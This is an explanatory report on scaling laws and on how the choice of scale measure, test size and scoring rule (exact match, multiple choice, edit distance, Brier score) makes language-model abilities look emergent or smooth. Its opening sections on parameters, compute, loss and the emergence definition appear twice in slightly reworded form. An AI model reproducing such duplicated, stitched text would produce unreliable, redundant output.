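# Measures of scale for neural networks and how they affect whether abilities look emergent

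## What scale and emergence mean for a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. A training procedure starts from random values and changes them gradually until the network does well on a body of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, acquire their abilities by training on text. Around 2020, developers began to build much bigger models, and some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, appeared only in the bigger ones. Researchers call such abilities emergent. To show that an ability is emergent, they plot performance against the size of the model or the amount of training. Any quantity used for the horizontal axis of this plot is a *scale measure*, and there are several to choose from.

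### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. During pretraining, the first stage of training, its only task is to assign a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. At each training step, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, and the training program compares them with the tokens that actually followed. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes those tokens more probable. A run of 100,000 steps with a million tokens in each batch processes 100 billion tokens.

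N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so C is a total amount of calculation, not a speed. As a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more operations.

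*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists N and D for several models of that period. The last column here shows the rule of thumb applied to three of them.

| Model | N | D | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

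Chinchilla is the smallest of the three by parameters and the largest by data and compute. Parameter and data counts also depend on what is included. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), some researchers leave the embedding parameters (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) out of N. When a model reads the same text more than once, D can mean either all the tokens it processed or only the distinct ones.

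### Loss and scaling laws

The predictions a model makes in pretraining are usually scored by cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. For example, if a model has read "The sky" and the text continues "is very blue", the loss on the next token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "is".

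| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| very | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| blue | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The three values add up to 4.159, so the loss is 4.159 / 3 = 1.386. A model that gave every correct token probability 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

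No model can reach zero loss on real text, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. The lower limit on the loss is the entropy of the text, its inherent unpredictability.

Loss falls with scale in a strikingly regular way. A fitted formula for that fall is called a scaling law, and Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give its general form:

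L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x stands for N, C or D, x₀ is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as x grows. The floor, L∞, is called the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, which estimates how far the model's probabilities still are from the true ones. Every tenfold increase in x removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, so the reducible loss is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

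For images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues fitted a floor of 3.12 and an exponent of 0.24 for parameters, so making a model ten times larger cuts the reducible loss by about 42 percent. For language the exponent was only 0.070, so the same increase cuts the loss by about 15 percent. The language formula has no floor because even the largest language models of 2020 were too far from it for its value to be estimated.

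A law in one variable holds only when the others are not in short supply. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore fitted N and D together, using more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is again the floor, the term with N is the penalty for too few parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for training on too little text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain that such a law is useful because a researcher can fit it to many small runs and forecast the loss of a large one before starting it. These laws are fitted curves, not laws of nature. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents need not be universal, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that the three-term formula often fits noticeably worse than other methods.

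Neither formula contains a threshold. If abilities simply followed the loss, they should improve smoothly too, which is why reports of sudden improvement drew so much attention.

### The definition of an emergent ability

The standard definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and say that extrapolating the smaller models' performance therefore cannot predict it. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, reports more than 5,500 citations for the 2022 paper.

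This definition contains two claims. The *presence claim* is that models' performance stays near chance up to some value of the scale measure and rises well above chance beyond it. The *prediction claim* is that nobody could have predicted the change by looking at the smaller models. Wei and colleagues join the two with "thus", but I don't think the presence claim alone implies the prediction claim.

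## What scale and emergence mean for a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts with random values for these numbers and changes them gradually until the network does well on a set of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, acquire their abilities from text in this way. Around 2020, developers began to build much bigger models, and some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, appeared only in the bigger ones. Researchers call such abilities emergent. To show that an ability is emergent, they plot it against the size of the model or of its training. Several different quantities can go on the horizontal axis of this plot, and each is called a *scale measure*.

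### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. During pretraining, the first stage of training, its only task is to assign a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. At each training step, the model makes these predictions for a batch of text, and the training program compares them with the tokens that actually followed. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. A run of 100,000 steps with a million tokens in each batch processes 100 billion tokens.

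In this report, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so C measures total calculation, not speed. As a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and training takes about four more to work out the corrections to the parameters.

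*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists N and D for several models of that period. The last column here shows the result of the rule of thumb for three of them.

| Model | N | D | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

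Chinchilla is the smallest of the three by parameters and the largest by data and compute. There is also more than one way to count parameters and data. Some researchers leave the embedding parameters (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) out of N, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes. When a model trains on the same text more than once, D can mean all the tokens it processed or only the distinct ones.

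### Loss and scaling laws

Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text during pretraining. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. For example, if a model has read "The sky" and the text continues "is very blue", the loss on the continuation is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to "is", "very" and "blue" in turn, treating each word as one token.

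| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| very | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| blue | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The three values add up to about 4.159, so the loss is 4.159 / 3 = 1.386. A model that gave every correct token probability 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

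No model can reach zero loss on real text, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. This unpredictability is the entropy of the text, and it sets a lower bound on the loss.

Above the floor, loss falls with scale in a strikingly regular way. Researchers call a fitted formula for that fall a scaling law, and Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give its general form:

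L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x stands for N, C or D, L∞ is the floor, called the irreducible loss, x₀ is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. The rest of the loss, called the reducible loss, estimates how far the model's probabilities still are from the true ones. Every tenfold increase in x removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, so the reducible loss is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

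For images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues fitted a loss floor of 3.12 and an exponent of 0.24 for parameters, so a model ten times larger has about 42 percent less reducible loss. For language the exponent was only 0.070, so the same increase cuts the loss by about 15 percent. The language formula has no floor because researchers could not meaningfully estimate one, even from the largest models of 2020.

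A law in one variable holds only when the others are not in short supply. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore fitted N and D together, using more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is again the floor. The term with N is the penalty for too few parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for too little training text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a law is useful in practice because a researcher can fit it to many small, cheap runs and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it. But these laws are still fitted curves, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents are not necessarily universal. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that the three-term formula often fits significantly worse than other methods.

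Neither formula contains a threshold. If abilities followed the loss, they should improve smoothly too, which is why reports of sudden improvement drew so much attention.

### The definition of an emergent ability

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the standard definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they add that it therefore cannot be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, reports more than 5,500 citations of their paper.

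This definition makes two claims. The *presence claim* is that performance stays near chance up to some value of the scale measure and rises well above chance beyond it. The *prediction claim* is that nobody extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the change. Wei and colleagues treat the prediction claim as a consequence of the presence claim, but an ability could be missing from every small model and still be predictable if some other measurement on those models indicated the scale at which it would appear. Testing enough models is sufficient to check the presence claim, but checking the prediction claim also requires specifying which extrapolation failed and what data the forecaster had.

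Arithmetic is the best-known case. On a test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). On the same test, the scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters), about five times as much compute.

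It can be hard to tell how abrupt such a rise is. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats the scores for three-digit addition alone: 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. There is no model between the last two, so the scores are consistent with either a sudden jump or a steady rise across that thirteenfold gap. Part of the steepness may also come from the scoring rule. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) now teaches this dispute alongside the definition of emergence.

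The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a better example for the claim about prediction. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then scaled PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it beat chance, so GPT-3's developers had misjudged what was missing even though they had the results from smaller models.

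Wei and colleagues plotted ability against training FLOP, with further plots against parameter count. The curves had similar shapes, which they attributed to most developers having raised compute roughly in proportion to parameters. They did not plot ability against the amount of training data, because many model families used the same number of tokens for every model size. In one case they plotted ability against perplexity on Wikipedia text. That curve looked similar too, because perplexity happened to track compute closely in the models they studied, and they warned that this might not last. The different measures of scale therefore gave similar curves largely because of how companies built models in those years.

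Wei and colleagues wrote that no single proxy captures every aspect of scale, and that it may be wiser to treat emergence as a function of many correlated variables. They also did not regard the threshold for an ability as fixed. On 14 tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, while a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, trained with less compute, did better than chance. They suggest better data as one possible reason, including more code and more languages, though nobody had run the expensive experiments that would isolate the cause. The threshold for following written instructions fell even further. A training method for this ability first worked only at 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A claim like "arithmetic emerges at 10²² FLOP" is therefore about one training recipe.

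### The older sense of emergence

Wei and colleagues trace their idea of emergence to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large systems behave. For example, physicists had every fundamental law needed to explain superconductivity some 30 years before they explained it.

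Anderson's simplest example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so a tenth as often. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, doing it at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms keeps its left- or right-handed form for good. The series has no obvious jump, but the description a chemist needs changes along it, because handedness means little for ammonia and is a lasting property of the sugar. Anderson did think that truly sharp transitions occur, but in the limit of very large systems.

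Temperature is a similar example. It becomes well defined gradually as particles are added, but physicists still count it as emergent because one number summarizes millions of positions and speeds. Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, observes that a single particle has no temperature, and that random fluctuations in the temperature of a group shrink as one over the square root of the number of particles. The fluctuations are about 10 percent for a hundred particles and 0.1 percent for a million.

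Krakauer and colleagues, writing from this tradition, object that a jump in a test score is not enough to show emergence. They think emergence requires a new, simpler description of the system's internal organisation that predicts its behaviour without referring to its small parts. They list five marks of emergence, of which at least some should be present: reorganisation with scale, a critical transition, compression, a new internal "alphabet", and generalisation to different tasks. A score can jump without any of these. For example, a half-written program may do nothing until someone adds the last control loop, but people don't call the finished program emergent. Training further weakens the case for calling a language model's abilities emergent, because it adjusts every parameter towards the behaviour that later surprises people.

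Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, replies that these abilities are emergent in the full sense. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, the ability belongs to the network as a whole, and nobody can derive it in practice from the parts. This description is fair, but it rests mostly on analogy with other complex systems and does not supply the simpler description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, accept that stricter test and report that studies of networks' internals have begun to meet it for a handful of abilities. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against it.

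A more modest reply seems stronger, namely that Wei and colleagues made a claim about curves, and that this claim can be true or false whatever it is called. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise treats the two senses of emergence as related but distinct.

This reply doesn't answer the part of the objection that concerns the horizontal axis. A physicist who heats a magnet varies one number, temperature, whereas "scale" in a language model covers both a huge body of interdependent text and billions of interdependent parameters. Some theorists already write scale as several variables. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats performance as a function of data, model size and training steps. A plot against any one of these variables can hide changes in the others.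 Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with a quarter of the parameters, over four times the text and similar compute. When someone reports that an ability appears with scale, it is therefore natural to ask which measure of scale they mean.

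## How the choice of axis creates or removes a jump

A plot of ability against parameter count can be redrawn with another measure of scale on the horizontal axis. If the two measures always rise together, the models keep their order and their scores, and only the horizontal distances between them change. This relabelling cannot affect the presence claim, because the same models have the ability as before. But it can change how sudden the rise looks and whether a forecaster would have predicted it.

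### Stretching and squeezing

The most common relabelling is the switch from an ordinary axis to a logarithmic one, on which every doubling takes up the same width. GPT-3 scored 1 percent on three-digit addition at 6.7 billion parameters (rounded to 6 billion above), 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. The steepness of the curve between these points depends on whether it is measured per parameter or per doubling.

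| Gap between models | Points gained per billion parameters | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 to 13 billion | 1.1 | 7 |
| 13 to 175 billion | 0.4 | 19 |

On a logarithmic axis the curve steepens and seems to take off. On an ordinary axis the same three scores flatten out.

The choice of axis can change the point at which an ability appears to emerge. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes several ways to find that point on a curve. One takes the steepest slope, which for addition falls in a different gap on each axis. Another takes the first point where the score passes a fixed level, which picks out the same model however the axis is relabelled. The paper's own method fits three straight segments to the curve and takes the first joint, which also depends on the axis because a straight line on one axis can be a curve on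 another. Havlík thinks it would be unfortunate if the steepness of a plotted curve decided what counts as emergent, and the addition scores support this concern.

The choice of axis also affects extrapolation. Suppose a score grows by 0.4 points for every billion parameters, so that models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters score 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 percent. A forecaster who extends a straight line on an ordinary axis correctly predicts 70 percent at 175 billion parameters. A forecaster who uses a logarithmic axis and assumes that each further doubling will add 1.6 points, as the last one did, predicts only about 10 percent. If the small models all score exactly at chance, neither axis helps, because the scores form a flat line on both.

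For loss and parameters, the scaling law determines the amount of stretching. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, invert the law to find the resources needed for a given loss. If the reducible loss falls as N^(−a), cutting it to a fraction r requires multiplying N by r^(−1/a). The table applies this to two published exponents, the smaller from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and the larger from Hoffmann and colleagues.

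| Exponent a | Growth in N for a further 10 percent fall | Growth in N for a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 4.0 times | about 9,100 times |
| 0.34 | 1.36 times | 7.7 times |

An ability might go from absent to nearly perfect while the reducible loss falls by 10 percent. With an exponent of 0.076, that rise covers a fourfold range of model sizes, so a family in which each model is twice the size of the last would include at least one model with intermediate performance. With an exponent of 0.34, the whole rise could fit between two neighbouring models and look like a jump.

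The two exponents describe different things, so they don't show that abilities became more sudden between 2020 and 2022. The 2020 law has no floor, so its 10 percent is a tenth of the whole loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent applies only to the part of the loss that comes from having too few parameters. By their formula, this part was about 0.08 for Chinchilla, so a tenth of it is less than 0.01. The 2020 study also left embedding parameters out of N, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out.

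Even within one model family, the amount of stretching depends on the text used to measure the loss. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws without a floor to several families of open models. For the Pythia family, the exponent was 0.050 on a set of trivia-style questions and 0.146 on computer code. Reducing the loss by 10 percent therefore takes about eight times as many parameters on the questions, but only about twice as many on the code.

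### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

The same law can turn a threshold in loss into a threshold in model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, suppose that performance on a task stays at chance until the pretraining loss drops below some value η, and improves from there. With the amount of training text fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^a, where N₀ is a constant. The ability is therefore present when

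L∞ + (N₀/N)^a < η

Subtracting L∞ from both sides and solving for N gives

N > N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/a)

The right-hand side is the size threshold, the number of parameters at which the loss curve crosses η. On this account, that number has no other significance. If η is at or below L∞, no model is large enough to reach it.

A small exponent makes the size threshold hard to forecast. If the true gap between η and L∞ is 10 percent smaller than a forecaster thinks, the ability will appear at 4.0 times the predicted size when a is 0.076, and at 1.36 times when a is 0.34. So an ability that depends on loss in a regular way could still appear at an unexpected model size.

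### Quantities missing from the plot

Relabelling requires that one measure fixes the other. Parameter count does not fix the loss, because the amount of training text matters too. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, an ability with a loss threshold η appears when

A / N^α + B / D^β < η − E

The values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Consider an imaginary ability that requires the reducible loss to be below 0.30. Solving for N at several amounts of text gives these size thresholds:

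| Training tokens | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| 150 billion | no number is enough |
| 300 billion | 340 billion |
| 600 billion | 51 billion |
| 1.4 trillion | 16 billion |

With 150 billion tokens, the data term alone is 0.305. A researcher who trained ever larger models on that much text would see a flat line at chance, because there is too little data for the ability to appear, and might conclude that scale doesn't help with this task.

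Leaving a quantity off the axis can also put models in the wrong order. By the table, GPT-3 lacks this imaginary ability, because a model trained on its 300 billion tokens would need about twice as many parameters. Chinchilla has the ability, with fewer parameters but far more training text. On a plot against parameters, the ability would seem to disappear as models grow. These numbers are only illustrative, because *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published fit describes Hoffmann and colleagues' own data poorly. But any law with separate terms for parameters and data can produce the same effect.

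Du and colleagues cite a real example. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-13B beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU knowledge test despite using less training compute. They attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering. A plot showing both parameter count (N) and training tokens (D) would still leave out the filtering.

Relabelling the axis never changes the order of the models. If a smaller model has an ability that a larger one lacks, relabelling can't explain the difference, so something other than size must contribute to it.

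A quantity missing from the axis can create a jump. Suppose a company trains its largest model on cleaner data than its smaller ones. A plot of performance against size then shows a jump at the last point, and some or all of it comes from the data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers usually study scaling laws with the architecture and training data held constant. A chart that mixes models from several companies does not hold these constant.

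The missing variable can be a property of the test items rather than of the model, and averaging over it can make a regular trend unpredictable. *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws* (Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an artificial example of ten imaginary systems and 1,000 test items in two groups. Scores on one group rise quickly and level off near the maximum, while scores on the other rise slowly. A power law fitted to the average scores of the seven smallest systems gave a wrong forecast for the three largest. A small neural network that was given each item's group forecast them correctly. The data were designed to make this point, and the paper calls the example exaggerated and concedes that the groups in a real benchmark are much harder to identify.

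### Gaps between models

A curve on a plot is usually a line drawn between a few points. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used only four GPT-3 models, because OpenAI offered the public no others. They had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last gap is a factor of 26, twice as large as the one that leaves the shape of the addition curve undecided. Finding out what happens within it would require paying to train models of intermediate size.

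A test with few questions can also hide gradual improvement. With 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1 percent, and a model that gets one question in a thousand right will score zero about 90 percent of the time. A climb from 0.01 to 0.1 percent therefore looks flat, even though accuracy has risen tenfold. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems to measure low scores accurately, and found that every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance. This undermines the presence claim for those tasks, at least if "absent" means exactly at chance. The distinction matters less to users, because 0.1 percent accuracy is as useless to them as zero.

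"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns against searching through many curves for striking ones. BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks that supplied many of the reported emergent abilities, has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families. Those figures multiply to about 88,000 possible curves, though the paper gives a total of about a million. A few would probably show a jump by chance.

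### The scoring rule

Schaeffer and colleagues' main argument is about the vertical axis. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 20 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 |
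|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | less than 0.01% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.05 |

The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as p rises, but the exact-match score stays low over much of the range of p and then climbs. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.3 points to the score, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds almost 5.

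Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but Zhao and Ren show that the calculation doesn't require independence. If every step has the same chance q of being right when all the earlier steps are right, the chance of getting all r steps right is exactly q^r. Differences between questions are a bigger problem for the formula. A model that gets half the sums completely right and every token wrong on the rest has a token accuracy of 0.5. For five-token answers, the formula predicts that it will get about 3 percent of the sums right, when it actually gets half of them right.

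To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models two tasks: multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, the exact-match score rose sharply at the largest model. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the models improved gradually with size. Since the outputs were identical, the difference between the two curves must come from the scoring.

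Schaeffer and colleagues say that the claimed abilities "evaporate" when the metric changes, but Berti and colleagues reject this description. I think they are right to, because using a second metric doesn't change the exact-match results, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The experiment does show that the small models were making progress that the exact-match score did not capture. That counts against the claim that the abilities could not be predicted from smaller models, since a forecaster with the edit distances could have extrapolated from them.

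Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. They also objected that a lack of partial credit can't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

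Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a sharp threshold. A model gets 1 point if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, only moves from 0.26 to 0.24. When they used the Brier score to rescore Google's LaMDA models on tasks where multiple-choice grading had shown a jump, the jumps disappeared.

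*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this argument: a model has a continuous hidden score, and the test records only whether that score exceeds a cutoff. This always produces a step on a single question. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and if the model reaches their cutoffs at different scales, the average rises gradually. The average jumps only if many questions flip from wrong to right at about the same scale, and the grading rule doesn't explain why they would.

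Schaeffer and colleagues also counted how many of BIG-Bench's metrics produce jumps. Their emergence score divides the difference between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model to the next. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. A separate list of emergent abilities, which a researcher had labelled by hand, included only 4 metrics, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

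This count is weaker evidence than it looks. A curve had to score above 100 to qualify, which Berti and colleagues point out is strict. Five models with results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60 percent get an emergence score of only 60, though most people would call that a jump. The formula also doesn't account for model size, so it can't distinguish a sudden improvement from a large difference in size between two models. The 39 metrics include several specialised measures of gender bias, so exact match and multiple-choice grading may dominate the list partly because so many tasks use them.

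Experiments with images show that a scoring rule can turn smooth improvement into an apparent jump. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. They got a similar effect with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a short series correctly. These experiments don't establish whether scoring rules produced the jumps reported for language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming large language models cannot have emergent abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes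 that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since Du and colleagues and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), among others, report sharp changes on continuous metrics too.

### Greedy and top-k decoding

The exact-match calculation uses the loss to get p, the probability the model gives to the correct token. This is the model's chance of outputting that token if it samples from its probabilities. In greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most probable token. If the correct token has a probability of 0.28, a greedy model always outputs it when every other token is less likely, and never outputs it when another token has a probability of 0.30. The loss on the correct token is the same in both cases.

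Yue and colleagues therefore measured rank instead of probability. Their metric, RBP_k, is the share of tokens in a text for which the correct token is among the model's k most probable ones. RBP₁ is thus the accuracy of greedy decoding, one token at a time. Larger values of k relate to top-k sampling, in which the model picks at random from its k best candidates. Across 24 models from four families, they found that

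−ln(RBP_k) ∝ N^(−a)

where N excludes embedding parameters. The fit was about as good as for ordinary loss when k was between 1 and 100. It broke down when k was 20,000 or more, in models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, perhaps because nearly every correct token then makes the list whatever the size of the model.

Assuming independent errors again, the chance that all n tokens of an answer are among the top k is RBP_k to the power n, which gives

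score = exp(−n · c · N^(−a))

for some constant c. This starts near 0, rises, and levels off near 1, so greedy decoding can also turn a smooth trend into an apparent threshold. For top-k sampling the argument is looser. The formula gives the chance that the correct tokens are all available to the model, and with k = 100 the model could still pick others.

In the formula from Yue and colleagues, multiplying model size N by n^(1/a) exactly cancels the effect of answer length n. On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer therefore moves the curve to the right without changing its shape, and the exponent a determines how steep the curve is. This differs from their statement that longer answers make the rise sharper.

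For the score to rise from 10 to 90 percent, N^(−a) must fall by a factor of 22. Yue and colleagues found exponents between 0.049 and 0.134 for greedy decoding, depending on the text and the model family. Even at 0.134, the rise would take about ten billion times as many parameters, which is too gradual to count as a jump, so the explanation is incomplete.

GPT-3's addition scores rose much faster. Fitting the formula to them gives an exponent of 0.91 between the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.93 between the 13- and 175-billion-parameter models. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent takes only about 30 times as many parameters. Three scores are a weak test, but they are consistent with a single smooth power law, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But the exponent is about seven times the largest Yue and colleagues measured on any text. The scoring rule can explain why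 exact-match accuracy stayed near zero while the models were improving, but not why they improved so much faster at addition than at predicting ordinary text.

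## Training compute and effective compute

Wei and colleagues mostly plotted ability against training compute, C, and lawmakers have since written it into law. Compute has an advantage over parameter count because it rises with the amount of training text as well as the size of the model. But it merges the two into a single number and doesn't reflect how well a developer used them.

### Where the 6 in 6ND comes from

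The rule C ≈ 6ND applies to dense transformers. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models, and "dense" means that every parameter is used to process every token. Almost all the parameters are weights in large tables. A layer receives a list of numbers x and calculates each output y by multiplying every input by a weight W and adding the results. Training then works backwards through the layers from the loss. At each layer, it starts with g, the effect that a small change in each output would have on the loss, and makes two more calculations for the same weights.

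| Step | Calculation | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|
| Make the prediction | yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ | 2 |
| Find each weight's effect on the loss | gᵢ xⱼ, added up over all tokens | 2 |
| Find each input's effect on the loss, for the layer below | Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ gᵢ | 2 |

Each step costs one multiplication and one addition per weight. This makes 6N operations per token and 6ND for D tokens.

The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as the comparisons between tokens that a transformer makes without using any parameters. For Gopher, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the true total as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, about 14 percent above the rule's estimate. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N has to be the number of parameters each token passes through.

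### One budget, many models

DeepMind designed Chinchilla (about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP) to use the same training compute as Gopher, so any difference in ability between the two must come from something else.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 academic subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-Bench, 62 tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, factual recall | 24.5% | 31.5% |
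| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |

A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 percent in June 2023. Chinchilla passed that level in March 2022. No one could have predicted this by extrapolating from compute, because compute had not changed.

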